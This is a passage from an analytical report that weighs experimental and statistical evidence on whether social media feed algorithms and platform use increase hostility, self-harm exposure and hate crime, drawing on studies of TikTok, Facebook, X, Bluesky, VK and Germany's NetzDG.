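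Chase's death cannot supply the missing comparison. If people in the group died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, about 1,500 of the 15 million would die that way each year, or nearly 60 every two weeks, even if the feed had no effect. It is also impossible to know which videos he would have received with the safeguard. It might have broken up the run of sad videos, or failed because he was searching for related material. The document establishes that TikTok had not applied the safeguard to his account, but not that the safeguard would have worked or that he would have lived if it had.

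His earlier viewing records might reduce the uncertainty. Bloomberg's first report describes the holdback group as people who kept the old version, but its follow-up, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026), describes TikTok as switching the safeguard off. If his account had the safeguard before 25 January and then lost it, a sudden change in his recommendations would be informative, though his mood and searches might have changed at the same time.

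The experiment was, in principle, large enough to study deaths. At the same assumed rate, about 750 people in the holdback group would die over six months, and an increase of roughly a tenth would probably be distinguishable from chance. But TikTok would need to match accounts to death records. And if the older feed endangered only one user in 1,000, even doubling those users' risk would add too few deaths to distinguish from ordinary variation.

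### TikTok's answers so far

In May 2023, two months after the internal review, TikTok told Congress that it did not believe its app had caused any user's suicide. When asked to list any cases in which such testing had harmed users, it referred to its community guidelines and did not mention the holdback experiment.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent TikTok 13 questions on 19 August 2026 and asked for answers by 1 September (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). They requested the number of minors in each group, the measures TikTok had used, and the complete results, including any difference in exposure to harmful, repetitive content. *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026) reports that Blumenthal was still demanding answers the day after the deadline.

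In October, a judge unsealed further allegations in New York's lawsuit against TikTok. The state says that in 2023 the company ran placebo tests of Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations. Thousands of users, including teenagers and children, allegedly thought they had reset their feeds when nothing had changed (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). A placebo controls for the expectation effects that were a problem in Project Mercury, because both groups believe they have had the treatment. But these users had asked for help with unwanted recommendations, and a TikTok product manager warned that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control. According to the state, TikTok used the comparison to study time on the app and advertising revenue.

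TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for them, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). That denial seems inconsistent with the December 2021 announcement, since it is hard to see how the safeguard made other users safer if those without it were no less safe. TikTok could respond by publishing how often users in each group, particularly teenagers, received long runs of videos about suicide, self-harm or dieting.

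## Experiments that change what people are shown

Researchers have randomly assigned users to different feeds and compared what the groups then saw, thought and did. These experiments test whether a feed changes the people who use it, which viewing records and internal documents mostly cannot show. Twitter's holdback study, by contrast, measured only the reach of posts. Most of the newer experiments took place around American elections and measured political attitudes. Users' feeds changed a great deal, but their attitudes changed slightly or not at all. None of the experiments could have detected a change in violence.

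### Switching ranking off

Meta worked with outside academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and left the rest on the ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton University's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

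In *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, which helped to lead the project, gives these changes in what people saw:

| Type of post | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change under the chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change under the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
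| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's ranking increased the share of uncivil content by about 75% and reduced the share of untrustworthy content by about 41%. Instagram's ranking did not increase incivility.

Switching to the chronological feed also cut the time participants spent on the platform by about a fifth. They spent 37% more time there each day than the average American user, compared with 73% more for participants on the ranked feed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, where other algorithms selected what they saw.

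None of this detectably changed people's attitudes. Guess and colleagues measured disagreement over issues, political knowledge and affective polarisation, which is how much more people dislike the other party than their own. Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no effect on attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a group of users. They saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitude changed. The other experiment removed all reshared posts. Iyer reports that this had no detectable effect on support for political violence, the measure closest to offline harm.

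However, the ranked feed was changing during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they estimate that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Some of the apparent benefit of ranking may therefore have come from temporary measures. The estimate is rough, because they defined untrustworthy news differently from Guess and colleagues and the period they studied doesn't exactly match the experiment's. It also covers only misinformation, so it doesn't explain why the ranked Facebook feed was less civil.

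### Switching ranking on

A person who leaves a ranked feed after years of using it may keep the habits and contacts they acquired there. By 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching from each feed to the other. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers compared the people in each group who switched with those who stayed on the feed they already used.

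Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of opinions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on the combined measure, at 0.02 standard deviations. The switching-off comparison had 3,759 participants and the switching-on comparison had 1,206, so a small sample doesn't explain the weaker result. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

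To see what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The ranked feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%) and fewer from news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%).

The researchers think the effects differed because of the accounts people followed. The ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, and some users followed them. By the end of the experiment, 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one of the conservative accounts that the researchers had identified, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Because of these new follows, if people who had switched had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained about 60%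 more posts from conservative accounts than it did for people who had never left it. Long-standing users of the ranked feed had already followed accounts that the algorithm helped them find, so they kept receiving posts from those accounts when the experiment moved them to the chronological feed.

Differences between the two groups of users could also explain the asymmetry. Users had to choose the chronological feed, and those who did were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they can't rule out differences in personality. A better test would assign new users to a feed at random and later switch some of them to the other feed.

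If the explanation is right, ranking has already influenced whom people follow, so a chronological feed is a poor guide to what they would have seen if their feed had never been ranked. Experiments that only switch ranking off would underestimate its total effect. The same could apply to a teenager who follows self-harm accounts that an app suggested, although Gauthier and colleagues studied only political content. X has since replaced the ranking system they tested.

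### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching people to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including the amount of news, the number of strangers' posts and the time they spend in the app. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) changed only the position or number of hostile political posts. It used a browser extension to reorder each person's X feed as it loaded, without X's help.

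*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes two experiments on 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, social distrust and support for partisan violence. The researchers observed users' normal feeds for three days, then ran the experiments for seven. In the first, with 727 people, they moved flagged posts far down the treated group's feeds, and that group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the second, with 529 people, they added flagged posts that matched the reader's own politics, and the treated group saw 23% more than the control group.

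After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, the first group reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, and the second about five points more. These differences in mood had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the results, although expectations might explain those of Meta's Project Mercury.

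The two estimated effects were about the same size, even though the first experiment removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts and the second added a quarter more. But both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second, so one effect could be several times as large as the other.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects last. For six months around the 2024 election, they altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users. They randomly assigned people to a control group or one of five new algorithms, and their final sample had 9,386 people. Two of the algorithms moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or that both parties'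 supporters might value. The fifth added reliable news.

Across all five algorithms, affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence. They found significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes they tested, so chance could explain such a small fall in polarisation, although all five algorithms reduced it.

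Both of these experiments started from feeds whose workings the companies control, so neither isolates the effect of ranking for engagement. Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues used it for an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election, described in Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to a chronological feed, a feed ranked by engagement, or a feed that reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

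The engagement feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used it came to think their network was more hostile to the other party than it was. They also underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts. Brady suggests in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that participants had seen other users arguing with the people who wrote such posts, and concluded that the network disapproved. The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

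The third feed showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more when using it. The two university accounts disagree about how it worked. Northwestern University says it was designed to be less likely to show toxic posts, while Kellogg Insight says it only made extreme users less prominent. If Northwestern's description is right, we would expect the drop in toxicity, but not necessarily the increase in enjoyment.

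### Hateful posts on an Indian platform

The American experiments were mostly about hostility between the two main parties. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, the economist Aarushi Kalra studied abuse of minorities, especially Muslims, on an Indian app similar to TikTok with about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, the company replaced the personalised feed of two million randomly chosen users with randomly selected posts. Another six million stayed on the normal feed as a control group. Users had agreed to such tests in the app's terms of service but did not know they were taking part. Kalra analysed about 232,000 active users who used the app in Hindi.

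Kalra counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective software scored its text above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This broad category includes sexist and homophobic abuse, but most of the toxic political posts were anti-Muslim.

In a month, people with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts than the control group. They also spent 35% less time on the app. The average hides opposite effects on different users:

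| Toxic posts viewed in a month | Personalised feed | Random feed |
|---|---|---|
| People who had viewed the most beforehand | 38 | About 19 |
| People who had viewed the fewest beforehand | 10 | 13 |

Personalisation doubled the number of toxic posts that the heaviest viewers saw, compared with the random feed, and cut the number that the lightest viewers saw by almost a quarter. This fits the paper's theoretical model, in which an algorithm shows toxic posts mainly to people who will keep watching. Heavier use of the app accounts for only part of the doubling. When their feeds were random, the heaviest viewers looked at 23% fewer posts of all kinds, and the share of those posts that were toxic also fell by about a third.

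The heaviest viewers saw 49% fewer toxic posts but shared only 34% fewer. Across all treated users, the chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing it rose by 18%. Kalra concludes that people sought out posts that the feed no longer gave them. The rate would also rise if people forward a roughly fixed number of such posts to friends, however many they see. In a survey, the most affected users reported spending more time on other platforms, so they may have replaced some of the toxic posts they had lost.

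The survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. This suggests that months of personalised feeds did not make most people noticeably more hostile than random feeds would have. The result provides little evidence about whether a few heavy viewers changed, or about people who did not answer. The phone surveys had a response rate of about 40%.

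The drop in use cost the company advertising revenue, and for every rupee lost, the average user saw only 2.5 fewer toxic posts. A random feed is also a crude way to reduce toxicity, because it makes everything less relevant. In another field experiment, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts and found that engagement fell. Stray and colleagues cite the team's work as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep some of it.

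But changing the feed does not always reduce engagement. The new algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time, likes or reposts when they demoted or added hostile posts. A company may be able to remove much of the hostility from a feed without losing much engagement if it leaves the rest of the feed alone.

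### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from how they changed the feed. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed showed people about 1.4 fewer uncivil posts per 100, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. These changes could have cancelled out if they affected attitudes in opposite directions. On X, Piccardi and colleagues removed about ten hostile posts per 100 and changed little else. They also selected people whose feeds contained at least 5% political content. The experiments defined hostility differently, but the one on X was clearly a more concentrated test of hostile content.

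Some of the results may not conflict. Even if the 23,000 Facebook participants had been split equally between two feeds, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make smaller effects easier to detect, but an effect of about 0.03, the size Stray and colleagues found, could still have gone unnoticed in 2020.

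The experiments' short duration is a less convincing explanation. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the Meta project's academic leaders, suggested that three months might have been too short to change attitudes. But Piccardi and colleagues found a change after one week, and the six-month experiment found one of similar size. These two experiments altered feeds in different ways, so comparing them is not a direct test of duration, but there is no sign that small effects grow large within six months. None of the experiments can rule out slower change over several years, or during adolescence, because the American ones recruited adults and lasted months at most.

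Other people's behaviour could hide some of the effect. As in Twitter's holdback study, people with chronological feeds still received posts that their friends had found through ranking. This was less of a problem on the Indian app, where users rarely followed each other. Politicians and influencers also have no reason to change what they post for the few thousand people in an experiment. If a platform changed everyone's feed, creators might respond, as European parties told Facebook they had done after its 2018 ranking change. Stray and colleagues expect this response to make the benefits of a better algorithm larger than they measured. They also could not alter phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

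Platforms differ in the content their algorithms can amplify. X in 2023 had many popular conservative activists, while Bluesky's users lean left. An algorithm that rewards engagement will promote different posts on each platform, and an owner can also deliberately change the algorithm. Even a precise result from X is therefore weak evidence about TikTok or Instagram.

### Why none of them could measure violence

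Serious violence is so rare that an experiment needs enormous groups to detect a change in it. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 commits a certain kind of attack each year, and that a new feed raises the rate to 1.5 in 100,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a rare event, the number of people they need in each group is approximately:

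n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly rates in the two groups, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.00001 and 0.000015, the researchers would have to follow about 7.8 million people in each group for a year. They could expect about 78 attacks in one group and 118 in the other. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 14 through chance, so a gap of about 40 would usually be too large to attribute to chance.

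More common outcomes need fewer people:

| Yearly rate under the old feed | People needed in each group to detect a rise of half |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 780,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 7,700 |

A 50% increase is also a very large effect. If ranking doubled the risk only among people who would otherwise commit a tenth of the attacks, the overall rate would rise by 10%. An experiment would need about 165 million people in each group to detect that.

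The experiments on volunteers were far smaller than this. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, Gauthier and colleagues would have had to repeat their seven-week study about 150 times to expect one attack among all the participants. Even the two million people with random feeds in India would commit only about 20 such attacks in a year, and the number could easily be 13 or 27 by chance. Kalra also relied on surveys to learn about users' lives outside the app. TikTok's holdback group was much larger, but the company has not published the results.

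Researchers would need fewer participants if they studied people at higher risk. If 1 in 1,000 of these people would commit an attack each year, 78,000 in each group would be enough. But researchers would have to find them and persuade them to take part, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to install a researcher's browser extension. An ethics board might at least allow an experiment that reduced the amount of violent material they saw, which could show whether the material had been contributing to violence.

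### Attitudes as stand-ins for acts

Researchers cannot count attacks in these experiments, so they measure attitudes that might lead to violence, such as dislike of the other party or support for political violence. These measures are useful only if changing the attitude also changes how many people commit attacks, and none of the experiments tested that.

People who dislike a group may not support violence against it, and those who support violence may not commit it. Stray and colleagues suggest that polarisation can lead to political violence, but acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars find limited evidence of a link between affective polarisation and support for such violence. Their experiment reduced dislike without detectably reducing support for violence, but the reduction in dislike was so small that a matching change in support would have been hard to see.

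The gap between supporting violence and committing it is wider. Suppose that in a population of 100,000, 2,000 people tell a survey that political violence is sometimes justified, and one person commits an attack that year. A better feed might persuade 200 of the 2,000 to change their answer without reaching the attacker, so the survey would show an improvement but the number of attacks would stay the same. If a worse feed pushed one more isolated person into violence, there would be two attacks instead of one, even if the average survey answer didn't change.

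Kalra measured an actual behavior, the sharing of hateful posts. Sharing them can hurt the people they target and spread hostility to others. But most people who share abuse never attack anyone, so a fall in sharing is only indirect evidence about violence.

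## Statistical studies of hate crime and political violence

The feed experiments were too small to measure effects on attacks, but whole countries have enough hate crimes for researchers to compare places or weeks. Economists have looked for chance events that gave some places more access than others to Facebook, Twitter or VKontakte (VK), a Russian network similar to Facebook. In Germany, the United States and Russia, they found that greater use of these platforms led to more hate crime, often only where hostility to minorities was already strong. This is the best statistical evidence that social media has contributed to violence, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of ranking, because none of the studies compared two ways of ordering a feed.

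### How an accident stands in for random assignment

A simple comparison of towns with many and few Facebook users would be misleading, because towns with many users might also have younger residents or more refugees, and either could affect the number of attacks. Natural experiments avoid this problem by using a chance event, such as an outage. If attacks fall while Facebook is down and nothing else has changed, Facebook was probably contributing to them.

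To study lasting differences between places, economists use what they call an instrument, an accident that left some places with more users than others. They then divide one difference by another:

effect of platform use = difference in hate crime ÷ difference in platform use

Suppose a chance event left some towns with 10% more social media users than the rest, and those towns later had 2% more hate crimes. If the event affected hate crime only by adding users, then the extra users caused the extra hate crimes. Researchers cannot prove that the event had no other effect on hate crime, but they can check that hate crime in those towns was not already following a different trend, and that the event does not predict outcomes that social media should not affect.

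### Attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. In *Fanning the flames of hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied whether Facebook contributed to the anti-refugee attacks that followed. A draft of the paper, Müller and Schwarz (2019), describes 3,335 incidents that two charities recorded between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds were damage to refugee housing, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson.

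In a draft paper, Müller and Schwarz tracked 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the national Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and calculated the share of each municipality's population that was active on the page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks on refugees rose more in municipalities where a larger share of people used the page.

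This pattern could arise even if Facebook had no effect. A shocking event might prompt both posts and attacks, especially in places with many AfD supporters. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), a blog critique of an even earlier draft, cites the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, after which both attacks and Facebook activity spiked.

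Müller and Schwarz used outages to answer this objection. In weeks when Facebook had a major outage or a municipality lost its internet connection, a surge in anti-refugee posts no longer coincided with extra attacks in places with many Facebook users. AfD posts about other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks. The link between anti-refugee posts and attacks also weakened when other news, such as the Brexit vote, drew attention away from refugees.

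The internet outages provide less evidence than they seem to, because few attacks would be expected during them anyway. The draft's summary statistics imply about 310 outages, counting each municipality in each week separately, out of nearly 500,000 such municipality-weeks. At the average rate, about two attacks would occur during all 310 combined. Even if outages had no effect, there would be roughly a one-in-eight chance of no attacks at all. The paper's test is more elaborate than a simple count, but it is still limited by the small number of expected attacks. The Facebook failures have less of this problem because they affected the whole country, and nine such weeks would normally include about 270 attacks. But with only nine weeks, a couple of unusually quiet ones could still affect the result.

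To separate Facebook use from support for the AfD, Müller and Schwarz also repeated the analysis using local activity on the Facebook page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. Marginal Revolution objects that only 21,915 people in Germany had verifiably interacted with that page, about five per municipality. That makes it a noisy measure of Facebook use, although random noise would normally hide a link rather than create one.

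The blog's better objection is that a feed that gradually changed people's views should still affect them during an outage of a few days. If an outage has an immediate effect, that suggests people were using Facebook to organise attacks, or that new posts were prompting people who were already hostile. Either would make Facebook a contributing cause. Müller and Schwarz describe Facebook as spreading hatred that had other sources. But if posts only prompt people to act sooner, an outage might delay attacks without preventing them.

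The New York Times reported two estimates from the early draft, and the blog quotes both. Attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average, and the effect accounted for a tenth of all anti-refugee violence. The second estimate, which would amount to about 330 incidents over the two years, is more useful for judging the overall harm because the first compares places with each other.

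### Early Twitter users in the United States

American police forces recorded about twice as many anti-Muslim hate crimes a year in 2015–17 as in 2010–14. The rise began around the time Donald Trump launched his 2016 presidential campaign. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) examined whether Twitter contributed to this increase. According to the American Economic Association's *Social media and inflammatory rhetoric* (2023), in a simple comparison, counties with one standard deviation more Twitter use had 7% more anti-Muslim hate crimes than other counties after the campaign began, but no more before it.

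To get closer to a causal estimate, they used the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, where Twitter first became popular in March 2007. Twitter let festivalgoers join by text message and showed tweets about the event on screens in the hallways. People who joined that month kept using Twitter after they went home, and their counties still had more Twitter users years later. Counties with more people interested in the festival might differ from others in ways that affect hate crime, so they adjusted for the number of followers of the festival's account who had joined Twitter in 2006. The number of these earlier followers in a county did not predict later Twitter use or a rise in hate crime.

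The full working paper, Müller and Schwarz (2022), estimates that one standard deviation more Twitter use led to a 32% larger increase in anti-Muslim hate crime. Before Trump's campaign, trends in these crimes were similar in counties with many and few Twitter joiners from the South by Southwest festival. The number of joiners from other 2007 festivals, such as Coachella and Burning Man, did not predict hate crime, and the number from South by Southwest did not predict car theft or other property crime.

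The 32% figure is for counties with very different levels of Twitter use. Müller and Schwarz measured use as the logarithm of the number of users, which has a standard deviation of 1.76, so a county one standard deviation higher has nearly six times as many users. The festival created far smaller differences. Counties one standard deviation apart in festival joiners differed by about 15% in Twitter use, and the paper's estimates imply that their growth in hate crime differed by only about 2%. The 32% comes from scaling up that 2%, assuming the same relationship holds over a much wider range of Twitter use.

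Scaling also magnifies any flaw in the instrument. If hate crime had grown 1% faster in the festival counties for some unrelated reason, the calculation would produce an apparent Twitter effect of about 13%. Only 155 of roughly 3,100 counties gained early users through the festival, so a few unusual counties could affect the estimate.

In 2025, Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* and got the same 32%. This confirms the calculations, but it isn't a second test of the festival as an instrument. They also found a weaker relationship when they weighted counties by population. The original estimate counts a county of 5,000 people as much as one of five million, so it describes the average county better than the place where the average American lives. But they also found a stronger effect in urban counties than in rural ones, so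 the effect does not simply shrink as population grows.

Higher Twitter use was associated with more anti-Muslim hate crime only in counties that already had at least one hate group, as listed by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organisation. The increase came entirely from crimes with a single attacker, so it is unlikely that people were using Twitter to plan attacks together.

### Trump's tweets and his golf days

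Müller and Schwarz also tested whether Trump's tweets about Muslims set off hate crimes. The tweets and anti-Muslim hate crimes tended to rise together, but Trump might have been reacting to the same events as the attackers. They therefore used his golf outings, which took place on about 92 days in 2017, as an instrument. He tweeted about as often on golf days as on other days, but he averaged 0.22 negative tweets about Muslims on golf days and 0.10 on other days. Hate crimes rose two days after the tweets associated with golf. An increase of one standard deviation in these tweets was associated with about 50% more hate crimes.

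Müller and Schwarz call this result suggestive, and there are good reasons for caution. The year had only 34 such tweets. The golf-based estimate is 18 times as large as the ordinary correlation between tweets and crimes. They also chose the two-day delay after seeing that the correlation was highest at that delay, which makes a chance result more likely.

Television could also explain part of the pattern. Cable channels, especially Fox News, mentioned Muslims more after these tweets, so an attacker might have heard about the tweets without using Twitter. But the increase in hate crime was concentrated in counties with many Twitter users, which suggests that television was not the whole explanation.

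### The VK founder's classmates in Russia

Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, while a student at Saint Petersburg State University. The first users were mostly his fellow students, whose friends and relatives at home soon joined. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore adopted VK earlier, and they still had more users in 2011. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, used the number of students from those years as an instrument for VK use in 625 cities. They adjusted for the number of students each city had sent a few years earlier and later, in case some cities had closer ties to the university.

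Bursztyn and colleagues used records of violent hate crimes from 2007 to 2015 from SOVA, an independent Russian organisation. They found no consistent effect of VK across all cities, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city had been before VK existed, which they measured by its vote for the nationalist party Rodina in 2003. In the cities where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users led to 21.7% more victims of hate crime, while the effect was close to zero where the party had minimal support. As a check, they looked at crimes from 2004 to 2006, almost entirely before VK existed, and found no such increase.

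On the same scale, the American estimate implies that 10% more Twitter users would lead to about 1.5% more hate crime in the average county. The Russian estimate should be higher because it is for the most nationalist cities, but that alone doesn't easily explain a fourteenfold gap. Both studies still support the idea that social media matters most where hatred already exists.

In Russia, unlike in the United States, the effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers. Bursztyn and colleagues think VK helped people with violent views find each other in their own city. It may also have made more people hostile. In 2018 they surveyed 4,447 people using a method that estimates how many people hold a view without revealing which ones do. Some people saw four harmless statements and said how many they agreed with. Others saw the same four plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities."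 The difference between the two groups' averages put the share who agreed with the extra statement at 38%. When asked directly, only 33% agreed.

More VK use raised the hidden measure of hostility but not the number of people who admitted to it. Surveys that ask people directly, as most of the feed experiments did, could therefore miss some changes in attitude. But the estimated effect is implausibly large. It implies that 10% more VK users would make another 9.5 in every 100 people hostile to some ethnic groups.

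### Germany's online hate law

If hateful posts contribute to violence, removing them should reduce it. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) allowed a test of this. From January 2018, large platforms risked fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove illegal hate speech promptly after a complaint.

In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2024), Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz studied Twitter users who had posted the most toxic tweets about refugees before the law. Afterwards, the toxicity scores of these users' tweets about refugees fell by 19% relative to other users'. Part of that drop is automatic, because the data excluded tweets that Twitter had deleted.

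After the law, offline anti-refugee crimes fell by 1% more for each standard deviation increase in a municipality's share of AfD followers on Facebook. Before the law, trends in these crimes had been similar in municipalities with many and few AfD followers. The result held after adjusting for the number of refugees and for support for the AfD at the 2017 election, so the end of the refugee crisis is less likely to explain the fall.

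This comparison can't give a national total, because the law may have reduced attacks everywhere. To estimate that total, Jiménez Durán and colleagues built a "synthetic" Germany, an average of 21 other countries weighted to match Germany's hate-crime rate before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic version. This estimate is less reliable than the local one, because countries define and record hate crime differently and because it would include the effects of anything else that changed in Germany at the same time.

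The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, so the law may have made attacks harder to organise. In a long-running household survey, social media users' attitudes towards refugees did not improve relative to those of non-users. If violence can fall while attitudes stay the same, the feed experiments could have missed an effect on violence even if they had measured attitudes perfectly.

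### The Capitol attack and conflict in Myanmar

In *Social Media vs. Democracy*, Müller, Schwarz and Shen (2026) used accidental differences in local Twitter use to study the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. More of the participants came from places with more Twitter use, and residents of those places were more likely to believe that the 2020 election had been stolen and to support the rioters. Bursts of donations to Trump from counties with high Twitter use followed his tweets questioning the result.

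After the attack, Twitter deleted Trump's account. His supporters then posted fewer toxic political messages and fewer claims of a stolen election, but donations and their private beliefs about the result hardly changed. Müller and colleagues could not separate the effect of the deletion from that of the attack, which might also have made people more careful about what they said in public. The small change in beliefs suggests that removing a source of false claims may come too late to change the minds of people who already accept them.

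In Myanmar, many people reached the internet mainly through Facebook's phone app, and the army's supporters used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In *When Facebook Is the Internet*, Tähtinen (2024) compared areas with and without mobile phone coverage, as a stand-in for access to Facebook. Access was not associated with more frequent or more intense ethnic conflict in general, but Tähtinen found suggestive evidence that it was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict in the region affected by the Rohingya crisis.

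An earlier version of the paper, Tähtinen (2021), found that access to Facebook reduced conflict on average, so the overall result depends on how the analysis is done. Phone coverage also lets people call for help, warn their neighbours and organise attacks without Facebook, and those effects could partly cancel each other out. Both versions found signs that Facebook could worsen conflict where ethnic tension was highest, in line with the American and Russian results.

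### Attackers, crime records and missing studies

All of these studies compare places or periods, and none measured what individual attackers had seen online. In the German data, the average municipality had about eight active users of the AfD page and fewer than one attack in two years, but the data don't show whether the attackers were among those users. Someone who never used Facebook might have acted after hearing a rumour from a friend who did. The attack would still be an effect of Facebook, but changing the attacker's own feed could not have prevented it.

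Social media might also change how many crimes get recorded. A victim who reads about hate crime on Twitter may be more likely to go to the police, and a local newspaper may cover an attack because people are discussing it online. Müller and Schwarz cite a national survey in which American victims of hate crime became, if anything, slightly less likely to report it after 2015. But the survey can't show whether reporting rose in the counties with the most Twitter users, and Müller and Schwarz found no county-level data that could show this.

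In Russia, recording bias should be worst in small cities, where few journalists work and SOVA might depend more on social media. Bursztyn and colleagues found larger effects when they left small cities out, which is evidence against recording bias as the explanation. In Germany, about half of the incidents in the study of 2015–17 came from the federal government's answers to questions in parliament. This source should be less sensitive to local Facebook use than news reports are.

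Another problem with the instruments is that researchers have used the same accident to explain several outcomes. *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz) used the festival as its instrument and found that Twitter lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2016 and 2020. *From Tweets to the Streets* (Gylfason, 2022) used the same instrument and found that Twitter increased protests.

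These findings don't invalidate the hate-crime result. If Twitter caused protests and the protests provoked attacks, Twitter still contributed to the attacks, though hateful posts in the attackers' feeds would then have had little to do with it. Twitter may also have moved the typical voter away from Trump while encouraging a few people to attack Muslims, so an average effect on voters can poorly describe the people who become violent. The festival would not be a valid instrument if it had affected hate crime by a route other than Twitter, for example by bringing other new technology to the same counties.

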